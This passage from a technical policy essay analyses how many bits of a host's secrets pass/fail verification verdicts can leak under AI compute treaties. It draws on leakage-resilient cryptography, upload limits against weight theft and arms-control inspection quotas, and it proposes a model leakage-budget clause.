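If one inspector receives T₁ pass/fail verdicts and another receives T₂, together they learn at most T₁ + T₂ bits. The bound also holds if they share verdicts during the inspection and choose their checks jointly, because their combined plan is still a tree with at most 2^(T₁+T₂) leaves.

A host that limits each inspector separately can therefore reveal the whole secret. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 1,024 and two inspectors may each run five checks on it. One uses the checks to learn the first five binary digits, and the other learns the last five. Each inspector alone is left with 32 candidates, but they can identify the number by combining their results.

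Under a fixed prior, two checks can each leak nothing about a question and still answer it when combined. Suppose the four training methods from earlier are equally likely, and a rival wants to know whether the developer used either A or D. One inspector learns whether the method is within the compute limit, and the other learns whether it uses synthetic data. Each inspector alone could still answer the rival's question correctly only half the time, but if they compare verdicts, they know the answer. The two leakages about that question sum to zero, while the capacities sum to 2 bits.

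The host should therefore keep one total for everyone who might share verdicts. In Cankaya's worst case, that total includes every verdict that reaches the inspecting government or any of its domestic companies.

### Repeating a noisy check

Randomly flipping verdicts reduces how much each one reveals, but an inspector who may repeat the check can take a majority vote. If the inspector starts at even odds on a yes/no fact and each verdict is flipped independently, the inspector's chance of being right grows as follows.

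| Chance of a flip | 1 verdict | 3 verdicts | 9 verdicts | 25 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 25% | 75% | 84.4% | 95.1% | 99.7% |
| 40% | 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 84.6% |

Boreale and Pampaloni prove that an inspector who repeats every check endlessly reaches the maximum leakage for the menu. Noise slows the inspector down, but it puts two secrets in the same group only if it makes their verdict probabilities exactly equal.

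A host could store the first noisy verdict and return it whenever the inspector repeats the check. However, the inspector could ask whether the number is above 900 instead of whether it is at most 900, so the system would have to recognise equivalent questions.

The inspector can also run the same check on many objects that share a secret. In the invented compute check, compliant dense models passed 98% of the time and compliant mixture-of-experts models 90% of the time. One verdict raises the chance of guessing the architecture correctly from 50% to 54%. If the developer uses the same architecture for 100 compliant training runs, and the errors are independent, the inspector can expect about 2 failures for dense models and 10 for mixture-of-experts models. The inspector could then guess the architecture correctly about 96% of the time from the number of failures.

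### When failures are rare and limited

A limit of T bits is not very helpful if T is 10,000. It allows any pattern of passes and failures, though in a normal inspection nearly every verdict should be a pass. Suppose the parties agree that checking stops at the k-th failure. The possible transcripts then fall into two groups.

1. Some inspections run all T checks with fewer than k failures. There are C(T,i) ways to place i failures among T checks, so this gives the sum of C(T,i) for i from 0 to k − 1.
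2. The others stop early or at the last check because the k-th failure occurs. Such a transcript is fully described by the positions of its k failures, so there are C(T,k) of them.

The total is

number of transcripts = C(T,0) + C(T,1) + … + C(T,k)

For T = 10,000 and k = 1, there are 10,001 possible transcripts, or 13.3 bits. The inspector can learn when the first failure occurred, or that none did.

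| Checking stops at | Most that 10,000 checks can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1st failure | 13.3 bits |
| 2nd failure | 25.6 bits |
| 3rd failure | 37.3 bits |
| 10th failure | 111 bits |
| 100th failure | 803 bits |
| No stopping rule | 10,000 bits |

The bound grows slowly with the number of checks. Doubling T adds about k bits, as long as k is small compared with T. A system that screened a million workloads a day for a year and stopped at the third failure could reveal at most 82.7 bits.

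Machine-learning researchers use the same counting argument to protect test data. An analyst who keeps adjusting a model after seeing its test results may produce one that does well on those test items but not on new ones. A reusable holdout is a test set that can be queried many times through an algorithm. The algorithm reveals information about the test data only when the test and training data give different answers, and only a limited number of times. The Ladder, a competition leaderboard design, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of one percentage point, a contestant can see at most 100 improvements, however many models they enter.

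Limiting the number of possible transcripts also limits the number of models the analyst can end up with. If the checks stop at the third failure or after 10,000 pass/fail answers, whichever comes first, there are at most 1.7 × 10¹¹ possible models. For a model chosen in advance, the chance that its accuracy on 10,000 random test items is off by more than five percentage points is below 4 in 10²². Multiplying the two numbers gives a chance of less than one in ten billion that any of the possible models is off by that much. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models, the same calculation would give no guarantee.

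### What an inspector can still do under a failure limit

An inspector can still learn a lot under a failure limit by choosing the right questions. Suppose checking stops at the first failure, and the inspector asks whether the secret number is at most 1,023, then at most 1,022, continuing down to 1. The checks pass until the threshold drops below the number, so the first failure identifies it. If all 1,023 checks pass, the number is 1, but a host that counted only failures as leakage would record no leakage.

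Allowing a few more failures makes this search much faster. The search is the same problem as the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, given a limited number of eggs.

| Checking stops at | Threshold checks needed to identify one of 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|
| 1st failure | 1,023 |
| 2nd failure | 45 |
| 3rd failure | 19 |
| 4th failure | 13 |
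| 10th failure, or no limit | 10 |

In every row, the inspector learns as much as the transcript count allows, so nobody could prove a tighter upper bound for a menu that includes all thresholds. To protect a secret this small, the parties would also have to restrict which questions the inspector can ask.

More detailed failure reports also raise the bound. If each failure can take one of m forms, the term C(T,i) in the formula becomes C(T,i) × mⁱ. For a series of 10,000 checks that stops at the third failure, the bound rises from 37.3 to 40.3 bits if reports distinguish technical faults from violations and both count as failures. It rises to 67.3 bits if each failure report includes one of 1,024 hashes.

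The limit works only for checks that compliant items rarely fail. If 1% of compliant items failed at random, the third failure would come after about 300 checks on average, and the inspection would rarely get close to 10,000. The parties might then be tempted to restart the count.

Each restart gives the inspector a new set of possible transcripts, and the capacities of these sets add up. Twelve monthly inspections of 10,000 checks, each stopping at its first failure, can reveal up to 159 bits in total. One annual inspection of 120,000 checks that stops for good at its first failure can reveal at most 16.9 bits.

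## How many leaked bits a secret can withstand

An inspection that reveals at most 16.9 bits would leave a random 128-bit encryption key with about 111 bits of min-entropy, far too many to guess. But the same inspection could fully identify one training configuration among 1,000.

Leakage-resilient cryptography has a rule for converting the number of leaked bits into an attacker's chance of success. The field deals with side-channel attacks, which exploit a device's running time, power use or other physical traces. *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Kalai and Reyzin, 2019) reports that the field has produced schemes that provably withstand some of these attacks. An inspector with a supply of pass/fail checks is in much the same position as such an attacker, except that the host has agreed to the leak.

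### Guessing the transcript

Suppose an attacker wants to forge the host's digital signature, and the best attack without any verdicts succeeds with probability p. The inspector has a better attack, which uses one of N possible transcripts. The earlier comparison with a blind inspector works here too. An outsider who picks a transcript at random and runs the inspector's attack on it picks correctly one time in N, and so succeeds at least 1/N as often as the inspector. But nobody can do better than p without verdicts, so

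chance of success with the transcript ≤ N × p = 2ᴸ × p

where L is log₂ N, the ceiling from counting transcripts. Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, in *Survey*, use the same argument to show that every function that is hard to reverse withstands a small amount of leakage, because an attacker could always have guessed the leaked bits.

The rule covers any attack, however much computing it needs, because picking a transcript takes almost no computing. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked can also try all N transcripts in turn, so L leaked bits reduce the computing an attack needs by at most a factor of 2ᴸ.

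The rule gives no protection when p is already 1/2. This is the case for a yes/no fact at even odds, or when an attacker has intercepted an encrypted message and wants to know which of two equally likely orders it contains.

### The same rule in terms of entropy

Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, state a matching rule for average min-entropy, the min-entropy that remains after the verdicts:

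H̃∞(X|Y) = log₂(1/V(X|Y))

If the transcript Y has at most 2ᴸ possible values, and Z stands for anything else the attacker knows, then

H̃∞(X|Y,Z) ≥ H̃∞(X|Z) − L

This is called a chain rule because the losses from successive leaks add up. Z can include spies' reports or the transcripts of earlier inspections. A 128-bit key that lost at most 40 bits last year and at most 10 this year still has at least 78 bits on average.

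The average is taken over all possible transcripts, so the actual transcript may leave less min-entropy. Dodis and colleagues also show that, for any small probability δ, the min-entropy given the actual transcript is at least the average minus log₂(1/δ), except with probability δ. If 88 bits remain on average, there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that the actual transcript leaves fewer than 68. If the chance were higher, those transcripts alone would push the average probability of a correct guess above 2⁻⁸⁸.

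The chain rule does not help with the private key in an ordinary public-key pair. The public key determines the private key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could work it out, and the private key's min-entropy is zero before any bits leak. The 2ᴸ rule still works if p is the best chance of success that any feasible attack has.

### The same bits against different secrets

| Secret | Leakage | What an attacker could then do |
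|---|---|---|
| Random 128-bit key | 40 bits | Guess it in one try with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 in 10²⁷ |
| Random 256-bit key | 40 bits | Guess it in one try with probability at most 2⁻²¹⁶ |
| One of 1,000 equally likely configurations | 5 bits | Guess it with probability at most 3.2% |
| One of 1,000 equally likely configurations | 10 bits | Know it for certain |
| Yes/no fact | 1 bit | Know it for certain |
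| One terabyte of model weights | 1,000 bits a day | Copy them in about 22 million years |

The first row is less safe than it looks. A state that could test 10¹⁸ keys a second for a year would have about a one-in-ten-trillion chance of finding a 128-bit key if no bits had leaked. After a leak of 40 bits, its chance could be as high as 10%. A host that expects such an adversary can switch to 256-bit keys, which takes very little extra computation.

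No similar remedy exists for the configuration, because its starting probability depends on what the inspector already believes, not on the host's random number generator as a key's does. If the inspector has already narrowed the 1,000 possible configurations to four, two bits are enough to identify the right one.

The inspector cannot use the same bits to learn two unrelated secrets. Suppose ten verdicts always identify the configuration, and the inspector also wants an independent random key. The rule limits the improvement in the chance of guessing both to a factor of 1,024. Identifying the configuration uses up a factor of 1,000, so the chance of guessing the key can rise by at most 2.4% in relative terms. However, the host rarely knows which secret the inspector wants, so it has to plan for all ten bits being used against each one.

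### Why 22 million years is false comfort

A one-terabyte secret contains 8 trillion bits, so a complete copy would take 8 billion days to leak at 1,000 bits a day. But a rival may not need a complete copy. If it knows that a model has between 10 billion and 10 trillion parameters and wants the number to within 1%, there are about 350 possibilities. Identifying the right one takes fewer than 9 bits, which would leak in under 13 minutes. A 3,000-character description of how the host trained the model takes up 24,000 bits even without compression, and would leak in 24 days.

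Neither leak would make the exact weights noticeably easier to guess, so a host that tracked only the weights would see no problem. Generating encryption keys from fingerprints raises a similar difficulty. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Reyzin and Smith, 2007), an overview with the same title as the 2008 paper, distinguishes two kinds of privacy. The basic requirement is that the full biometric reading stays hard to guess. A stricter one is that published data must not help anyone work out properties such as a person's ethnic origin or diseases.

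Even a long secret may not withstand a small leak. Alwen and colleagues describe a function that ignores all but a tiny part of its key. If the function uses only the first 128 bits of a 10,000-bit key, an attacker who learns those bits has broken the scheme, even though almost 99% of the key is still secret.

### Keys that can lose bits safely

Cryptographers have designed schemes that stay secure after much larger leaks than the 2ᴸ rule alone would allow. These schemes rely on different assumptions about the leak, not all of which fit an inspection.

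| Model | What the attacker may learn |
|---|---|
| Bounded leakage | Anything about the key, up to a fixed total number of bits |
| Continual leakage | Anything about the current key, up to a fixed number of bits before each refresh |
| Only computation leaks | Facts about the parts of the key that are in use at the time |
| Bounded retrieval | Anything about a very large key, up to a total that may itself be very large |

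**Bounded leakage** is the closest match. Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan introduced it for public-key encryption in 2009. Alwen and colleagues describe it as an oracle that answers a fixed number of one-bit questions about the key and ignores later ones. The attacker may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. An inspector with a fixed number of pass/fail checks can do no more than this attacker, so the guarantees carry over to the host's keys.

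One way to build such a scheme is to use a function that gives the same public value for many different keys. The host holds one of these keys, chosen at random. An attacker who knows the public value and some leaked bits still cannot tell which key the host holds, so any working key the attacker finds will probably be a different one. But designers choose a function for which finding a second key is infeasible, even for someone who has the first, so no feasible attack can succeed often. In one of Alwen and colleagues' examples, the key is a list of numbers. With ten numbers of 256 bits each, the key is 2,560 bits long, and the scheme stays secure even if about 2,300 of them leak, minus a safety margin.

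*Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* (Hazay, López-Alt and colleagues, 2014) shows how to turn any standard public-key encryption scheme into one that tolerates a chosen amount of leakage.

For a secret key that two computers share, hashing is a simpler precaution. A suitable random hash function condenses a partly leaked secret into a shorter key that is almost perfectly random. According to Dodis and colleagues' 2008 paper, the safe length of the new key is

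remaining min-entropy + 2 − 2 log₂(1/ε)

where ε limits how much the new key's imperfections can help an attacker. They consider 2⁻⁸⁰ small enough in practice. A host that expects to lose 40 bits and wants a 128-bit key should therefore start with 326 random bits, because 326 − 40 + 2 − 160 = 128. The verdicts must not depend on the choice of hash function or on the finished key.

Alwen and colleagues point out that ordinary encryption can tolerate leakage only before the attacker sees the encrypted message. After that, the attacker could ask for the first bit of the decrypted text. An inspecting state that had recorded the host's encrypted traffic could do the same if the agreement permitted checks on the traffic's contents.

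**Continual leakage** schemes suit inspections that go on for decades and would eventually exceed any fixed limit on leaked bits. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* and Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues' *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*, both from 2010, allow unlimited leakage in total as long as the key's owner keeps refreshing the secret key, while the public key stays the same.

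Kalai and Chen (2011), in *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage*, describe the model as a game. In each period, the attacker chooses a question with a short answer, learns the answer for the current key, and requests a refresh. The refresh has to be random, because if it were predictable, the attacker could ask for a few bits of a future key in each period and know the whole key by the time it came into use. Their scheme stays secure even if the attacker learns almost half of the key in every period, provided that nothing leaks about the random numbers used in each refresh.

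The game allows questions only about the current key, so this protection carries over only if the host erases old keys. Erasing them conflicts with Cankaya's plan to let inspectors rescreen old records with newer software. If the host has to keep session keys so the evaluation environment can decrypt those records, later checks can still leak information about the keys.

A model's weights can be partly refreshed. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests that the host regularly shuffle the order of the model's neurons in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged. Pieces of the weights that a thief copies on different days then no longer fit together, unless the thief can put the neurons back in a standard order. But shuffling doesn't change the number of neurons.

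In 2004, Micali and Reyzin proposed the assumption that **only computation leaks**, meaning that any part of the key its owner does not access during a period cannot leak in that period. Alwen and colleagues find this reasonable for attacks that measure power or radiation, but not for viruses or attacks that read a computer's memory.

An inspection can partly meet this condition by design. Only the data behind the challenged hashes enter the evaluation environment, so a verdict cannot depend on an unrelated key that stays outside. But the environment has to load a model's weights to repeat its computation, so a verdict can depend on them. The records outside may also share facts with those inside. For example, a verdict on one training run is evidence about every other run with the same architecture.

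**Bounded retrieval** protects a key by making it enormous. Alwen and colleagues' main example is a virus that can send out a lot of data, but not many gigabytes, because that would be too slow or costly. The owner stores a huge random key, and the scheme reads only a small part of it each time, so it stays fast to use. The host could protect its keys this way. Model weights are also huge, but their size alone doesn't give them the same protection. A bounded-retrieval scheme is safe because its designers made sure that no short summary of the key is enough to break it, and nobody designs weights that way.

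All of these schemes protect keys, which the owner can choose at random and which matter only for what they unlock. The host can't replace a fact about an existing model's design with a new random value, or spread it over a longer secret. Once the inspector knows that a model is a mixture of experts, no refresh can make that fact secret again. The 2ᴸ rule and the chain rule still apply to such facts, but the host can protect them only by limiting the verdicts that depend on them.

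### How much data may leave a server hall

Some proposals for AI security tolerate leaks that would be disastrous for a short secret. Redwood Research suggests capping the total data that leaves a model's servers, so that even an attacker who controls the servers cannot send out the weights. The cap has to leave room for the model's replies to users. Redwood Research estimates that a leading model's replies over its lifetime will probably total at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the weights.

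Compression could reduce this further. The host would place a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, on both sides of the cap. The weaker model would predict the stronger one's text, so only corrections to its predictions would have to cross the cap. In Redwood Research's optimistic case, each token (a word or part of a word) would take 0.1 bits. Ten trillion tokens would then fit into 125 gigabytes, an eighth the size of a one-terabyte model.

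The essay's author, who does not claim to be a security expert, gives a 25% chance that upload limits can cheaply prevent the theft of weights by anyone who doesn't get past the data centre's physical security. The author gives a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence. Even a cap that worked perfectly would let through enough data to leak every short secret the host has. The essay contrasts weights with emails and source code, which are much smaller.

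Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, report that Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures include limits on outgoing data. They tested instead a limit on traffic between groups of AI chips. Large-scale training needs far more of this traffic than answering users does. In their small test cluster, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second and answering text queries about 10 kilobytes per second. They found that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would prevent rule-breaking training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

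*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes another limit of this kind. The inspector tests how well an approved computation predicts the data leaving the host's servers. A better prediction leaves fewer bits that could carry the results of a secret workload.

Cankaya's working paper contains both a generous tolerance for leaks and a very strict one. The generous one applies at the host's servers, where the host might smuggle the results of forbidden AI work past the network taps. Useful amounts of such work produce a lot of data, so a low enough limit on hidden channels can make it impractical. Cankaya considers keeping these channels below kilobits per second much more achievable than eliminating them.

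The strict tolerance, under which a leak of even fewer than ten bits could matter, applies to the evaluation environment. The inspector's own programmable computers work there, and if they were malicious, they could select the most valuable facts to send out. Cankaya says the environment might fill only three server racks, so it would be practical to guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

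| Limit | What it should prevent | What it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's upload cap | Theft of the full weights | Less data than the full weights, in the best case |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit between groups of chips | Large-scale training | 1 megabyte per second, or about 690 billion bits a day |
| Cankaya's target for the host's servers | Secret AI work by the host | Less than kilobits per second; 1 kilobit per second is 86 million bits a day |
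| Cankaya's evaluation environment | Leaks of the host's secrets to the inspector | Practically nothing, since even single-digit bits could matter |

Cankaya's warning about single-digit bits concerns hidden channels, which would carry information beyond the agreed verdicts. Nine bits about a model's design do the same harm if they leak through the verdicts. Counting possible transcripts guarantees a limit of nine bits only if there are at most 512 of them. That allows nine pass/fail checks without a stopping rule, or 511 if checking stops for good at the first failure. The system in the working paper would screen millions of workloads a day, and even with that stopping rule, the limit for one million checks is 19.9 bits.

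## Writing a leakage budget into an agreement

A system that screens millions of workloads a day can still keep to a leakage budget of a few bits, because only what leaves the evaluation environment counts against the budget. The environment can check thousands of items and release one verdict for the whole batch.

### One verdict for 3,200 challenges

Cankaya and colleagues give a formula for how many items an inspector needs to sample. If a host misreports a fraction p of its records, k random challenges include at least one false record with probability

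1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 challenges find at least one about 96% of the time. The formula for this probability does not include the total number of records, so the same number of challenges works for a small cluster and a very large one.

The cost in bits depends on how the environment reports the results.

| What the environment releases | Possible outcomes | Most it can reveal |
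|---|---|---|
| A separate pass or fail for each item | 2³²⁰⁰ | 3,200 bits |
| A pass, or the first failing item | 3,201 | 11.6 bits |
| One joint pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |

The inspector is equally likely to learn of a violation in all three cases, so a larger sample need not reveal more bits. To detect 0.01% misreporting with the same confidence, the inspector would need about 32,000 challenges. Separate verdicts could then reveal 32,000 bits, but a joint verdict could still reveal only one. The larger sample does take more of the host's computing time, because the environment has to repeat more of the declared work. Twelve monthly joint verdicts can reveal up to 12 bits a year, or about 19 bits if the result can also be "inconclusive".

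When a joint verdict is a fail, the inspector does not know which item failed, so neither side can work out what went wrong. The verdict also doesn't show who is to blame. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from attempted evasion, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or software that misjudges an unusual case. If the batch mixes records from ten companies, the inspector doesn't even know which company to question. A separate joint verdict for each company would identify the company, but would use 10 bits a month instead of 1.

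A single false alarm also fails the whole batch. If the check wrongly fails one compliant item in 1,000, a fully compliant host will fail 96% of joint checks of 3,200 items, by the same formula as before. Even with one false alarm in 10,000 items, the host would fail 27% of its monthly checks, or about three a year.

The parties can reduce this problem by tolerating a few failures. Suppose a batch of 8,000 items fails only if at least four items fail. If false alarms occur at a rate of one in 10,000 items, a compliant host fails about 0.9% of the time, while a host with 0.1% false records fails about 98% of the time. The joint verdict still uses 1 bit of the leakage budget. This calculation assumes false alarms are independent, but a software bug could affect hundreds of similar items at once. A tolerance is also unsuitable for violations that might leave only one or two false records in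 the sample.

The inspector can wait to provide a diagnosis until someone needs it. Each month, the inspector releases a joint verdict and, if the batch fails, runs a second check to identify the first failing item, which reveals another 11.6 bits. In a year without failures, the inspector never runs the second check. Naming the first failing item in every monthly report would reveal 140 bits a year.

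### No agreement yet has a limit in bits

No treaty, draft treaty or AI verification proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to set a limit in bits on what verdicts may reveal. Cankaya's working paper comes closest. It calls for a "pre-agreed budgeted rate" of faults, because each deliberate fault can leak one bit, but does not propose a number.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, wants a technical body to specify what an AI monitoring system can reveal beyond the compliance claim. The body would also test how much leaks when inspectors repeat their queries or combine the answers with other data. Daley gives no figure for how much leakage to allow. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a ban on developing artificial superintelligence. Its *Article IX* would require reports to the treaty's Executive Council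 to keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible". A host could argue that a report broke this rule, but could not cite a numerical limit.

Numerical leakage budgets exist for other purposes. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a way to get help from a cloud language model without exposing private documents to it, using a ledger to limit leakage, measured in nats. In one test, the documents contained a secret code with a million possible values. With a budget of 4 nats (5.8 bits), the paper's upper bound on the chance of revealing the code was 34%. A budget of 16 nats gave no guarantee because it exceeded the 13.8 nats in the code, although the code never leaked in the tests at that setting.

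The looser budget had little effect on answer quality, because two-thirds of the answers needed no more than 16 nats. Parties to an agreement could easily make the same choice and settle on a ceiling that never restricts inspections because it is larger than the secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* recommends deriving the budget from the risk the user is willing to accept.

### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes a ten-year agreement and uses the monthly check of 3,200 items.

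> 1. **Secrets.** This limit protects the weights, code and training data of the host's AI models, the settings the host used to train them, and the encryption keys for its records.
> 2. **Measure.** Each check uses a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that a recipient could tell apart, whichever outcome occurs.
> 3. **Ceiling.** All checks together may use at most 40 bits in a calendar year and 300 bits over ten years. Each year, 20 bits are for monthly checks, and the other 20 are reserved for follow-up checks after a fail or an inconclusive result.
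> 4. **Outcomes.** A monthly check has three outcomes: pass, fail and inconclusive. The result arrives at a fixed time. A missing, late or unreadable result counts as inconclusive.
> 5. **Recipients.** A single budget covers everyone who may see the results, including the inspecting state's agencies and companies and any other state with which it shares them.
> 6. **Exhaustion.** The host may refuse a check if too few bits remain for it, and this refusal is not a breach. The host must keep its records, and the inspector may check them once the next year's budget begins. If a fail remains unexplained, a joint commission may order a physical inspection.
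> 7. **Unused bits.** Unused bits expire at the end of the year.

Counting outcomes measures leakage crudely, but both sides can do it without agreeing on the inspector's prior or the value of the secrets. The upper limit it sets on leakage also holds if the inspector chooses each check based on earlier results. A pass has to count as much against the budget as a fail, because a long series of passes can identify a secret number.

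The agreement has a ten-year ceiling because many secrets last longer than a year. With only an annual limit, the inspector could receive 400 bits about the same model over the life of the agreement. The 300-bit ceiling covers every monthly check, which together use 190 bits, and leaves enough to trace nine failed batches. But 300 bits is still more than a 256-bit key contains, so a host that must keep old records readable for ten years should protect them with longer keys.

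Whether unused bits should carry over is harder to decide. An inspector whose bits expire has a reason to use them on unnecessary checks in December, but one who can carry them over could save them for several years and use them all on one new model. The model clause mostly prevents the unnecessary December checks by restricting the reserve to follow-up checks. With that restriction, the host loses little by insisting that unused bits expire.

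The sample should be random, and neither side should be able to influence it. Cankaya and colleagues describe a coin-flip protocol that would work here, although they use it to disguise details of network traffic. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

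### A year under the clause

The twelve monthly checks cost 19.0 bits, which fits within the 20 bits set aside for them.

Suppose the check in May fails. The inspector uses the reserve to ask for the first failing item. That check can return any of 3,200 items or "inconclusive", so it takes 11.6 bits from the reserve and leaves 8.4. The result identifies a hash, which the host's manifest links to a particular piece of work, such as one answer to a user's request.

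The inspector still needs to know why the item failed. If the repeated computation did not reproduce the recorded output, the host may have made false claims about how it ran the model, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the work may have been something else entirely. The inspector could ask whether the item fails again when the environment repeats the computation, and whether the output matches a different approved version of the model. The reserve covers five such questions with three possible outcomes each.

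| Check | Number | Bits each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly joint verdict | 12 | 1.58 | 19.0 |
| First failing item in May | 1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Follow-up questions | 5 | 1.58 | 7.9 |
| Year | 18 | | 38.6 |

If another batch fails in September, the inspector will learn that it failed but will not have enough bits to trace the item.

In a year without failures, the inspector will probably learn far less than the ceiling. An inspector who expects a pass 99% of the time learns about 0.014 bits from each pass, or 0.17 bits from all twelve. The parties still count 19 bits against the budget, because they can't verify what the inspector expected.

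### Four ways to set the limit

**A single cap in bits**, as in the model clause, treats all secrets alike. The host's best argument for this cap is that better analysis cannot get around it. Daley warns that a host must consider what an adversary might later infer from stored data with future AI systems, and a limit on the number of possible transcripts applies to those systems too. The inspector can use the bits for whichever questions turn out to matter, including ones nobody anticipated at signing.

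However, the inspector could use the whole budget to learn small secrets. Ten bits can identify one training configuration among 1,000, so under a cap of 40 bits a year, the inspector could learn four such choices.

**Separate caps for each secret** would prevent this. If the host allowed verdicts to reveal at most 2 bits a year about its choice of configuration, an inspector who started with no idea of that choice would have at most a 0.4% chance of guessing it after the first year. In return, the inspector could ask for a high cap on the weights, which are much harder to steal through verdicts.

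It is difficult to decide which caps a verdict counts against. Unless the parties have measured a check, they have to assume that all the information in its verdict could be about the configuration. At 1.58 bits per check, that assumption would limit the inspector to one check a year.

Measuring how much a check reveals helps, but it reopens the disagreement about the inspector's prior. In the earlier compute-limit example, one verdict could reveal 0.11 or 0.91 bits about the model's architecture, depending on that prior. A 2-bit cap on the architecture would allow 18 checks at the lower figure but only 2 at the higher one. Setting a separate cap for each secret also shows the inspector which secrets the host values most.

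**A closed list of approved checks** limits which questions the inspector can ask rather than how many answers they can receive. The host can examine and test each program before approving it, and the inspector cannot narrow down a value by changing the threshold. The inspector also benefits because there is no leakage budget to use up.

But each month's new records produce new verdicts, so a list of permitted tests does not by itself limit the total number of verdicts over ten years. A list also becomes outdated. Cankaya's plan to rescreen old records with newer software would force a cheating host to anticipate tests that do not exist yet. With a closed list, the host knows which tests it has to fool and can object to new ones.

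**A plain quota of inspections** is the simplest limit to enforce, and arms-control treaties already use it. The host knows how many visits to plan for, and the inspector has a right to each of them. The main precedent is New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Treaty text*, 2010). It was to last ten years, with an extension of at most five (Atomic Archive, *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) (2010)*), so it could not run beyond February 2026.

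The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017, since updated) describes two annual inspection quotas. Each side could carry out ten Type One inspections at bases with deployed launchers, where it could count the warheads on one missile of its choice, and eight Type Two inspections at sites that held only non-deployed systems. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation in the treaty.

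These quotas limited the number of visits but not what inspectors could learn on each one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year and New START only 18. But each New START inspection covered more, and some gathered information that would have required two inspections under START I. An AI agreement would have the same problem on a larger scale. Twelve inspections of 3,200 items each could reveal up to 12 bits if inspectors gave one pass/fail verdict per inspection, or up to 38,400 bits if they gave one per item.

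The best arrangement probably combines a closed list of routine checks with a total cap, in bits, on those checks and any that the parties add later. It would set separate caps only for a few small secrets, and only where both sides had measured the checks.

None of these methods can determine how large the limit should be. Daley recalls that in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Two governments could just as easily fail to agree on whether the limit should be 20 bits or 40. They could at least calculate how much each limit would allow to leak about a given secret, which nobody can do for a number of visits.

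### When the budget runs out

A leakage budget that runs out could give a violator a period safe from inspection. The host sees every verdict, so it knows how much of the budget remains and could wait until the inspector has used it all before starting a forbidden training run.

The inspector can partly address this by checking the records later. The host must keep the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, so the inspector can still challenge November's work in January. A host that is afraid of being caught at all gains little from a two-month delay. But some violations do their harm immediately. Daley objects that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

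Reserving bits for routine checks deals with this better. Under the model clause, follow-up checks cannot use up the monthly allowance, so a host that misreports 0.1% of its records in November still has a 96% chance of failing that month's check. The inspector may not have enough bits left to trace the failure, but also has sources that do not depend on the verdict budget. Baker and colleagues' proposals include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

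The parties could also allow the inspector extra checks in exchange for a concession. For instance, each additional bit could reduce next year's budget by two bits, which would discourage idle curiosity without raising the ten-year ceiling. Alternatively, each extra bit that a state takes from the other side could entitle that side to an extra bit in return. This reciprocity works best between states with similar amounts to hide, because a state with no advanced AI of its own would be giving up information that hardly anyone wants. It also leaves the host's loss unchanged, so extra checks would still need a ceiling.

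Another option is to move from verdicts to fuller access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet ready. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps that disclose progressively more and end by attributing the problem to technical error or malice. The prospect of a physical inspection gives an honest host a reason to help explain a failure before the reserve runs out.

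The model clause requires an unexplained fail before inspectors can enter the building. If an empty account were enough, an inspector who wanted to get in would only have to use up the budget. A host could also drain the reserve by deliberately causing a series of inconclusive results, so the parties need to agree on an allowance for faults, with an investigation once the host exceeds it.

A stricter rule would treat an empty budget as a failed inspection. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns AI agents that check each other's reasoning, uses a similar rule: if an audit begins when the checking budget is zero, the result counts as inconclusive, and the cautious response is to reject the proposed action. This makes sense when rejecting an action does little harm. In a treaty, it would allow an inspector to make any host fail by asking enough questions to use up the budget.

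The clause also has to protect a host that refuses a check because the budget is used up. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, an uncooperative state can be presumed to have committed a violation, and suggest that an AI agreement could work the same way. Without an explicit exception, a host that refused a check to stay within its leakage limit could be accused of hiding something.

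### Several agreements with the same host

A host may have several inspectors at once. Uppsala University (2026) identifies three models in past arms-control agreements: states inspect each other, the agreement creates a new organisation to inspect, or an existing organisation takes on the job. The first is the most common. For AI, Uppsala University suggests a hybrid system with three layers. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while building multilateral institutions. A host could then have both kinds of inspector during the transition.

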